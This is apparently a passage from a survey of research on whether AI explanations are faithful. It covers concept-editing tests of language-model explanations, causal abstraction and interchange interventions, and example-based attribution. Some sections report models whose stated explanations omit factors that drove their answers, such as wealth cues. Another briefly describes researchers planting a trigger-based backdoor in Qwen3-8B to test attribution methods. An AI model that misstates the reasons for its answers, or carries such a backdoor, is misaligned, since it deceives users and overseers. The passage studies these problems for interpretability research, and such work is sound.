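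GPT-4o did the supporting work: it listed the concepts, wrote the edited questions and judged which concepts each explanation cited. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to every version of 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. Because a question has only a few concepts, they used a statistical model that lets each question's estimate borrow information from the others. The average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets, were:

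| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three models, scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven temperature, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never cited it. Their tasks had an effect of 0.03, and the explanations always cited them. A third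 concept, the activity they had signed up for, had almost no effect and was never mentioned. The plain correlation between the concepts' effects and how often GPT-4o's explanations cited them is −0.5, and the statistical model gave a score of −0.34.

When an edit removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man asking for help. Their caution had therefore depended partly on the mention of wealth, not only on the ambiguity they cited. Matton and colleagues think this reflects safety training, which teaches models to avoid answers that could be harmful. When an edit swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick him. Across the questions, GPT-4o's explanations more often omitted the influence of safety training, and GPT-3.5's more often omitted the influence of social bias. The score treats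 both kinds of omission alike, though omitting social bias is arguably more harmful.

The medical explanations had similar gaps. In a question about a young woman with signs of anorexia, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

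*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) later found similar problems in clinical models. It removed the concepts that models had cited and found that only 19.2% of 156 cited symptoms drove the answer. The share was highest for anatomical concepts, at 31.8%. These figures may overstate the problem, because removing one symptom does not change the answer if another is enough for the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

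Other researchers question whether such tests suit this kind of explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process works, and that asking for an explanation can change the model's performance. The second point matters less for Matton and colleagues' test, because they collected the answer and the explanation in the same response. However, their results may not hold when the same model answers without explaining.

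*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion using a different test, which measures whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Across seven domains, the explanations improved these predictions by a normalized 11.0 to 36.5%. The two findings are compatible, since an explanation that omits gender can still help a reader predict how the model treats skills and age.

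Two recent proposals try to make a model's stated reasons match the concepts that affect its answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into the input, checks whether the decision changes, and rewards the model for mentioning the factor only if it did. Rewarding mentions alone would teach the model to list everything. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) changes the answer instead of the explanation. It deletes every concept that the explanation did not cite and asks the model again, so those concepts cannot influence the new answer. A possible drawback appears in the bake-sale question, where deleting the men's wealth would make the explanation more complete, but the GPT models would then often call the man who asked for help incompetent.

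### What an edit changes, and which concepts are on the list

All of these results depend on each edit changing one concept and nothing else, which is doubtful even when careful people do the editing. Many of the restaurant review edits replaced a large part of the text, and the workers who checked them labelled only the four concepts. An edit could also have changed a review's length, tone or emphasis without anyone recording it.

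*RATE* (2024) shows that the same problem occurs with language models. It studies reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training, and has GPT-4o rewrite each response to change one attribute, such as sentiment. A second rewrite then changes the attribute back. If the rewrites changed nothing else, the scores would return to their original distribution, but they did not. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original, so that both texts contain the changes GPT-4o makes in any rewrite. This helps only to the extent that those changes are the same in both rewrites.

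Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, check every edit for side effects. They keep an edited text only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two other concepts changed. Otherwise, they give the model feedback and have it try again, up to five times. The check can find changes only in concepts on the list.

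The choice of concepts limits every method in this section. If people choose food, service, ambiance and noise, an analysis of those concepts won't reveal that a model gives longer reviews lower ratings. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have the model being explained propose the concepts, by comparing texts that it put in different classes. On the disease posts from LIBERTy, the three models they tested recovered the symptoms used to create the data. On film reviews, each model proposed different concepts, which could mean that the models use different cues, or only that they describe the same cues differently.

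The researchers then drew a causal graph linking the concepts to the prediction and tested whether the concepts it marked as direct causes could predict the model's answers. For Gemini 2 Flash, these concepts predicted 67% of its diagnoses, compared with an average of 61% for other sets of concepts and 33% for guessing among the three diseases. The simple classifier used in this test failed to predict about a third of the diagnoses, either because it missed how the concepts combine or because the model also used something that wasn't on the list. The graph cannot show which, because the method assumes that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts.

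## Testing a proposed algorithm by intervening inside the network

Tests that change only the input, such as rewriting a review, can show how much a concept affects a prediction, but not how the network gets from the input to the prediction. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes this process. Researchers write the algorithm as a small causal model, in which a rule computes each variable from others, and match its variables with places inside the network. The algorithm is a faithful explanation if intervening on one of its variables has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

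### Swapping one internal value

Suppose a network receives three numbers a, b and c and outputs their sum. A researcher proposes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. As a causal model, this is

S = a + b

Y = S + c

where S is the intermediate sum and Y the output. The researcher also has to propose where the network holds S, for example in a hidden value h₁.

An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3 and the output is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9 and the output is 15. In the causal model, setting S to 9 while processing the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the source and records h₁, then runs the base, replacing h₁ with the recorded value before the remaining layers run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 12, which is not the correct answer for either input.

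An output of 12 does not establish that h₁ holds a + b. If h₁ held b + c instead, the swap would insert 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would also be 1 + 11 = 12. The source (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because swapping in a + b still gives 9 + 3 = 12, but swapping in b + c gives 1 + 14 = 15. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

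A network can answer every input correctly and still have an interchange intervention accuracy below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. It is right on all four possible inputs, but its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each allows 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them.

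The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter, since it requires agreement under every intervention that the matching covers:

τ(network's state after intervention I) = algorithm's state after intervention τ(I)

Here τ translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables. Any claim that the algorithm is faithful depends on this translation, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, makes explicit. A failed test can therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, or only that the researcher matched its variables to the wrong internal values.

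### Learning where the variable lies

Early studies matched each variable with its own group of neurons and tried the possible groups one by one. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that this can miss a correct algorithm, because one neuron may help represent several variables.

A second adding network has two hidden values, h₁ = S + 2c and h₂ = 2S − c, and its output is 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂, which always equals S + c. The base (1, 2, 3) gives hidden values (9, 3), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (21, 12). Replacing only the base's S with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12, but swapping h₁ gives 13.2 and swapping h₂ gives 7.8. This is because S moves the hidden values along the direction (1, 2), while c moves them along the perpendicular direction (2, −1). The base's hidden values are 3 × (1,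 2) + 3 × (2, −1). Changing only the part due to S gives 9 × (1, 2) + 3 × (2, −1) = (15, 15), and the output is then 12.

Distributed alignment search learns such directions from examples. It rotates the hidden values of the base and the source into new coordinates, copies one or more coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the two agree more often. The network's weights stay fixed.

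Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They trained a small network to solve the task, and the search located two variables in it, "the first pair matches" and "the last pair matches", with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. The search also reached 100% on this model, for a variable that records whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal".

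The two perfect scores reflected different kinds of representation. The language model's supposed implication variable could be split into separate representations of the two words, so it stored both words rather than the relation between them. The variables in the matching task could not be split this way.

A network that adds three numbers can give the same false impression. Suppose it copies a, b and c into three hidden values and adds them all in one step. A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0) replaces the sum of the first two values and divides the change equally between them. Replacing a sum of 3 with 9, for example, turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3). The output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. Such swaps always succeed, although the network never computes a + b by itself, and so do swaps along the directions for b + c and a + c. Swapping only the first hidden value gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9,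 which shows that the network holds a separately. Swaps for a variable can therefore be perfectly accurate even if the network stores only the values from which that variable could be computed.

### Swaps that use an idle route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a more serious problem in 2023, which they called an interpretability illusion. Swapping activations along a learned direction can produce the predicted output through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

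For example, suppose a network has three hidden values: h₁ = a + b + c, h₂ = a + b, and h₃, which is 0 for every input. The output is h₁ + 2h₃, so h₂ has no effect on it, and h₃ could affect it but never does. For the base input (1, 2, 3), h₂ and h₃ are (3, 0), and for the source input (4, 5, 6), they are (9, 0). The intervention replaces the base's average of h₂ and h₃, 1.5, with the source's, 4.5, by adding 3 to both values. The pair becomes (6, 3), and the output changes from 6 to 6 + 2 × 3 = 12.

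This swap succeeds for every pair of inputs, and a search that rewards accuracy could well select it. Yet deleting h₂ and h₃ would not change any ordinary answer. The swap takes the value of a + b from a place that doesn't affect the network's output and writes it to a place that is normally inactive. Swapping h₂ or h₃ alone has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in language models. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that the proposed definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would accept, and that the reported cases came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about what a swap needs to establish. In the example, the swap does control the output, so it would help someone steer the network, but the explanation is still false as an account of how the network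 adds numbers. Deleting the chosen place and checking whether ordinary answers change would expose the error, but in a network with spare copies of a value, that check could also reject a correct explanation.

### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but a variable could also lie along a curve or in some more complicated pattern. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map between network and algorithm can take any form, then under some conditions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, summarise the conditions: the network must give the right outputs and be large enough to fit the algorithm, and its layers must lose almost no information.

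This is because a hidden state that retains the whole input also determines every variable that an algorithm could compute from that input. A complex enough map can read the variable from the hidden state and, after an intervention, select a hidden state from which the remaining layers produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues also reported learned maps with 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. A method that finds the same algorithm in trained and untrained networks has the same fault that the model randomization test detects in saliency maps.

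Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning some of the maps, even with multi-layered reversible networks. But this difficulty comes from current search methods, and better ones would find more meaningless maps.

One response is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. If a simple weighted sum can recover a variable, the network's later layers can probably use it too. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model holds a causal variable in a non-linear form. But small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols non-linearly, so the restriction can miss real structure. The restriction also doesn't fully solve the problem, since rotations alone made the copying network match three different algorithms.

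Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a system implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, because the map then gives complete control of the system in the algorithm's terms. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in untested cases. For example, a child who solves the matching task with shapes and smiling faces might be using a general idea of sameness, in which case the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An explanation built on a contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because the map does not determine how the system would treat arrows.

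They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that the variables they located helped predict a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and its variations included prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

The reply is persuasive about what makes an explanation useful, but it gives up the idea that interchange intervention accuracy alone can show which algorithm a network uses. The adding networks illustrate a possible further test. Suppose a + b never exceeded 10 in training, and the network is then given the input (8, 8, 1). A network that computes a + b first would get an unfamiliar intermediate value of 16, which might cause an error, while one that computes b + c first would get only 9. A pattern of errors that depends on a + b would support the first algorithm in a way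 that successful swaps on familiar inputs can't.

### Where an interpretation works

Most proposed algorithms score between chance and 100%. An accuracy of 78% could mean that every swap is slightly unreliable, or that the algorithm is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these two cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. To guard against groups that exist only by chance, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to a group.

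Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. They deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. Using distributed alignment search, they found a place inside the network where this variable had an accuracy of about 78%. In most of the well-explained inputs, "A and B" was false, which makes the answer the same as C, so the place seemed to hold C rather than the answer. They then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the whole structure of the formula. This result also counted against an alternative formula, "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer for every input.

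Researchers applied the method to a case where the failure was already known. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google language model, was given ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and asked questions such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps supported this mainly for the first three statements and the last one. When a classifier sorted unseen inputs by position, accuracy on the set it picked out was 90%. With a classifier that used features of the model's internal state, accuracy was 98%.

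But high accuracy within a group can be misleading. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the place where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. Accuracy on unseen cases was only 14.3%. When they grouped the inputs, swaps among English-speaking cities and swaps among Spanish-speaking cities each succeeded about 98% of the time. However, a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so it succeeds even if the chosen place has nothing to do with language. They conclude that the place doesn't represent language in general. Their method needs people to supply the task and an initial hypothesis, and they tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

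### Which swaps to run, and how many

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, which uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm matches a network. But *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test, and this choice can greatly change the result. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used smaller versions of it as the simplified models. One version kept the 256 of 512 units in a hidden layer whose values varied most. The small and large networks agreed 99% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Either figure alone therefore reflects the testing procedure as much as the explanation.

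Asiaee also supplies error margins, which researchers often leave out. To estimate an accuracy to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

randomly chosen swaps. A margin of 0.05 with 95% probability takes 738. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate the accuracy. Asiaee's method therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks at them. A version that adapts to how much the results vary confirmed an accuracy of at least 0.90 for the network with 256 units, at the 10% setting, after 64 samples. A simpler version needed 1,141.

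The method also lets a researcher concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, and it corrects the average for this choice. Asiaee states that a narrow interval around 0.99 guarantees only the estimate for the chosen kind of swap, not that the algorithm is the right one. The interval would be just as narrow for the copying network or the idle route.

### Checking the measure on known systems

Testing whether interchange intervention accuracy detects wrong explanations requires systems whose correct explanation is already known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a gas of simulated particles that obeys a simple gas law, a population of predators and prey, logic circuits, a simulated microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. They wrote the correct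 high-level model and the map for each system by hand, then made invalid versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions. They compared more than thirty measures, and those based on causal interventions separated valid explanations from invalid ones most reliably.

They then designed six subtler failures that ordinary input and output data could not reveal. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of them. It missed the other four partly because it compares only outputs, so an intermediate variable can have the wrong value without affecting the score, and partly because it copies only values that occur on real inputs.

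Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error, which detected all six. It intervenes on one or more variables of the algorithm, makes a matching change in the system and averages the difference between the results. It also adds random noise to the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies.

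This kind of test should detect the idle route in the adding network. Raising h₃ and lowering h₂ by the same amount does not change their average, so it should have no effect if only that average matters, but it changes the output. However, the noise can push a system into states it never normally reaches, and in one experiment it raised the error for a valid explanation, which made the invalid one harder to tell apart from it.

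For most of the systems and failures, about 30 interventions were enough to tell good explanations from bad. But detecting a wrong explanation that differs from the right one on only one input in a thousand takes thousands of tests, whatever the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a map can still be contrived to pass the new measure, so it doesn't answer Sutter and colleagues' objection.

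### A text explainer trained with interchange interventions

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same swaps to train a language model to explain classifiers that take both an image and a text, such as a detector of offensive memes. The classifier's encoder turns the image and text into a hidden representation, and its final part turns that representation into a label. Both parts stay fixed during training.

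The explainer starts from the hidden representation. GPT-2 Small turns it into a sentence, a further component compresses the language model's outputs into a list of numbers, and a copy of the classifier's final part predicts a label from that list. Training combines four aims:

- The sentence should resemble an explanation written for that example, by people for two of the datasets and by GPT-4o with human checking for the memes.
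- The copy should give the same label probabilities as the original.
- The copy's weights should be close to the original's.
- After an interchange intervention on a random 20% of the neurons, carried out in the same places in both, the copy and the original should still agree.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that if the copy becomes identical to the original, the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. They tested the method on three datasets and four classifiers. For each test, they moved the classifier's hidden representation to a point where its label changed, then checked whether the explainer's label changed in the same way. The score also counts how often the explainer produced a usable answer. The full method beat two versions trained without interchange interventions in 10 of 12 cases, by margins from less than half a point to about 34 points out of 100. The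 exceptions were one classifier on the memes and one on a dataset about whether an image supports a sentence. Two annotators also rated how well 150 explanations justified the classifier's label. The full method averaged 2.49 out of 5, and the version trained only on the written explanations averaged 2.29.

These results show that the explainer often predicts the same label as the classifier under the altered conditions, but not that the reason it gives is correct. When asked whether a picture showed a storm, one classifier answered "yes", and the explainer wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues read this as evidence that the classifier may rely on a shortcut. Changing the picture to colour and running the classifier again would test this directly, but their faithfulness score doesn't include that step.

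The design makes this gap likely. The compressing component receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the sentence. These scores can include information about the label that the sentence leaves out. The proof relies on this extra information, since it assumes that the language model and the compressing component together reproduce the classifier's hidden representation exactly. A sentence of a few words could hardly contain all of that. The training therefore ties the explainer's internal numbers to the classifier much more firmly than it ties the words, which it trains to resemble the written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about explainers trained on human-written reasons still applies to the words the user reads.

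## Explaining a prediction by similar training examples

An explainer can show similar training examples instead of giving written reasons. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives such explanations roughly the form "I think this is a cat because similar images I saw were cats". It compares this to how people decide by recalling earlier cases, and cites a report that users had more confidence in predictions explained by cases than by features. Such an explanation is faithful only if the network treats the images as similar and that similarity is relevant to its prediction.

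### How a relevance metric chooses the examples

A relevance metric measures how strongly a training example is related to the case being explained. The explainer scores every training example and shows the one or few with the highest scores.

To compute the score, the explainer first turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The simplest list is the pixels, which doesn't involve the model. Another option is the hidden representation, either from the last hidden layer or from all the hidden layers joined together. A third is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has 153,803 entries for the bird classifier. A new photograph has no label, so the explainer computes the loss using the class that the network predicted. Two photographs have similar gradients if training on either one would move the weights in a similar direction.

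The method then treats the two lists of numbers as vectors and compares them by distance, dot product or cosine similarity. Distance measures how far apart the vectors are. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

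### Fourteen metrics, three tests

Hanawa and colleagues applied each of the three comparisons to pixels, the last hidden layer and all hidden layers, which gives nine metrics. The other five compare gradients, and two of these are the plain dot product and cosine. The influence function estimates how much the loss on the new case would rise if the training example had been left out. It is also a dot product of gradients, but with a matrix between them that describes the curvature of the loss. The relative influence function is the cosine version of the influence function, and the Fisher kernel uses a different matrix.

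They put each metric through three tests:

- The model randomization test, applied here to rankings of training examples, requires the trained and random networks to give nearly unrelated orders.
- The identical class test requires the top-ranked example to belong to the class that the model predicted. A dog offered as the reason for the answer "cat" fails.
- The identical subclass test merges a dataset's classes at random into two new ones and trains a model to tell those two apart. If cats and frogs land in the same new class, the top-ranked example for a cat should still be a cat.

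The data were two sets of images, two of texts and two of tables, and the models ranged from logistic regression to an image network with 2.2 million weights. Each experiment used 500 test cases and ran ten times. The last two columns give the average share of cases that passed:

| Relevance metric | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
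| Distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, raw input | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
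| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | **0.996** | **0.753** |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only metric that did well on all their tests. But only the randomization test is relevant to faithfulness, and they describe passing it as a minimal requirement. They also applied it leniently, passing distance and cosine on the last hidden layer even though, on one of the tables, these metrics' rankings for the trained and random networks had correlations of about 0.6.

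The class and subclass tests measure plausibility, and a faithful explanation can fail them. If the bird classifier responds to feeders, the training photograph it treats as most similar to a cardinal at a feeder may be a blue jay at a feeder. Showing the blue jay would help the programmer find the fault, but the class test would count it as an error. Hanawa and colleagues defend the test by arguing that people ignore an algorithm once it seems to make mistakes, so an odd example could lead them to reject a model that works. The subclass test also depends on the model distinguishing the subclasses. When they plotted the hidden representations, the clusters were fairly clear for handwritten digits but vague for CIFAR-10, so some failures on CIFAR-10 may come from the model and not the metric.

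The near-perfect class score of gradient cosine has a simple cause. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are the model's errors on them, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the label. Suppose such a model gives the new photograph probabilities of 0.9 for cardinal and 0.05 for each of the other birds. Its error is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). A training cardinal with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the error (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so cos(r, r′) is 1. A training blue jay with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has the error (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), and cos(r, r′) is −0.5. Pixel values are never negative, so cos(x, x′) can't be negative either, and this blue jay scores below zero however closely its photograph resembles the new one.

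The metric therefore uses the training label, which the hidden-layer metrics never do, so the class test largely checks for information already in the formula. The subclass test is harder to pass this way. On that test, the error term alone did no better than chance, and the full gradient cosine scored 0.753, barely above the 0.738 for the cosine on all hidden layers.

### Why the length of a gradient matters

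The influence function and the dot product of gradients also use the labels, but they did much worse. Suppose the new photograph has the gradient (1, 0), and two training photographs have the gradients (1, 0.1) and (5, 8).

| Training gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.995 |
| (5, 8) | 5 | 0.53 |

The dot product ranks (5, 8) above (1, 0.1) because (5, 8) is more than nine times as long, even though it points in a rather different direction. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranks (1, 0.1) higher.

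Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the dot product repeatedly selected the few training examples with very long gradients, whatever the class of the test case. In logistic regression the gradient is the error multiplied by the input, so an example that the model gets badly wrong tends to have a long one. Switching to cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, usually helped. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it raised the Fisher kernel's class score from 0.20 to 0.93 but the influence function's only from 0.10 to 0.12, so length can't be the whole reason for the influence function's failure.

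Influence functions may still estimate influence well despite these scores. An example that the model gets badly wrong may well have affected the weights more than a typical cardinal did, but it is a strange one to show someone as a similar case.

### Similar examples and responsible examples

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the dot product of hidden representations is the exact answer to a rather artificial causal question. Suppose one small step raises a training photograph's score for "cardinal", whatever its label, by adjusting only the weights that turn the last hidden layer into that score. The new photograph's score then changes by the step size times the dot product. If the two hidden representations are (1, 3) and (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01, it rises by 0.05. Real training uses the labels and changes the earlier layers too, so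 the dot product shows little about how the training photograph actually affected the prediction.

Li and colleagues then tested whether similarity can identify the training examples that cause a model's errors. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabeled, and ranked the images by how much each seemed to harm predictions on a clean set. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, similarity of hidden representations scored 0.216 and random ranking 0.198, a predictable result because this metric ignores labels. Gradient similarity, which uses labels, scored between 0.35 and 0.40.

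In their other experiment, they planted a backdoor in the language model Qwen3-8B. Some training examples taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context, while others paired the same trigger, in a different context, with the right answer. Hidden-representation similarity found many of the harmful examples, with a score of 0.492, though the score varied widely between runs. It also flagged 21% of the harmless look-alikes, twice as many as random selection would. Gradient similarity did no better than chance when it used the loss on the whole response, and only somewhat better (0.221) when it used the score of the answer itself. So the metric that does best in one test can do badly in another.

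Look-alikes also lowered scores in *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tracing language models' outputs to training data. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine of hidden representations ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, scoring 0.989. After the researchers added safe examples written in the same style, such as refusals of toxic requests, the score fell to 0.585. Gradient cosine fell from 0.567 to 0.442. Gradient cosine still beat the dot product of gradients on every model in both settings, which supports Hanawa and colleagues on vector length.

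Shared wording can have the same effect as shared style. In earlier tests of tracing facts to training passages, the correct passages often shared words with the model's statement, so simple word matching did well. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by changing names in the training passages, for example from Microsoft to Google. On the smallest of their three models, gradient cosine then placed 49% of the relevant passages in its top 50, compared with 38% for hidden representations. On the largest, both found 63%.

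*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) applies the class test to language models, checking whether the top-ranked training example has the same task, source or safety label as the new case. On the safety labels, the off-the-shelf text encoder GTE-Small did better than both the paper's proposed method and a gradient-based one. Such an encoder can sort texts by topic without access to the model being explained, which is a good reason not to treat the class test as evidence of faithfulness.

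*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed several attribution scores on networks with random weights. One gradient-based method, TRAK, still did better than chance at spotting flipped labels and at predicting the effects of retraining on subsets of the data. Which examples matter seems to depend partly on the data and the network's design, even before training. If so, a metric whose ranking changes only partly in the randomization test may still depend on the model.

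Even a sound metric may produce a poor set of examples. Suppose the new case has the gradient (1, 1), and the training set contains two copies of a photograph with the gradient (1, 0.2) and one photograph with the gradient (0.1, 1). The copies have the higher cosine similarity to the new case, 0.83 against 0.77, so the top two examples are the same picture. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) scores the set as a whole by how closely a weighted sum of its gradients reproduces the gradient of the new case. A weighted sum of one copy and the other photograph reproduces it exactly, which no weighted sum of the two copies can do.

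A more modest explanation makes no causal claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves the training texts closest to its output according to its own encoder. The paper calls this "Similarity not causation" and does not claim that the retrieved texts influenced the output. Such a list can be faithful to what the model represents as similar, but it doesn't explain why the model produced the output.

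### Models that predict from the examples

Another way to justify saying that a model made a prediction because of similar training examples is to let the retrieved examples make the prediction. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fine-tune a language model on a classification task as usual. They then run all the training texts through it and store each text's representation from the layer before the output. Finally, they replace the output layer with a simple classifier that uses these representations.

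They tried three such classifiers. The k-nearest-neighbours method finds the k training texts whose representations are closest to the new text's and predicts the label that most of them have. A decision tree sorts texts into groups by a series of rules and gives a new text the majority label of the training texts in its group. L-means divides the training texts into two or three clusters and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster.

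Su and colleagues found only small losses in accuracy when they tested three language models on detecting toxic statements and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nearest neighbours changed accuracy by between −0.77 and +0.96 percentage points, and the largest loss for any of the classifiers was 2.82 points, with L-means. With the DeBERTa model, the decision tree caught about 12 percentage points fewer of the toxic statements, but this had less effect on accuracy because three-quarters of the statements in the toxicity data are benign.

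The neighbours' votes determine the prediction, so listing the neighbours is a built-in explanation. Su and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the new classifier, which can disagree with the original network and doesn't explain that network's answers. The claim also holds only if the user sees every example that voted. Suppose the five voting neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are a blue jay, a cardinal, a blue jay and two cardinals. The prediction is "cardinal", but most of the nearest three are blue jays. Su and colleagues propose showing the nearest few whose majority matches the prediction. This makes the explanation consistent with the prediction but leaves out some of the evidence against it. The problem is worse for the other two classifiers, where thousands of examples may have voted.

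Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, train a second predictor alongside a network's own output layer. It adds up the new case's similarities to a few training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. The training objective favors correct predictions by the network, agreement between the two predictors, and a small number of examples. The paper defines faithfulness as the share of test cases on which both predict the same class. When the second predictor was fitted to a finished network, the network stayed accurate but agreement was low with few examples. When the second predictor was used alone, agreement was perfect by definition but accuracy fell. Joint training produced high agreement, and the network was about as accurate as one trained separately.

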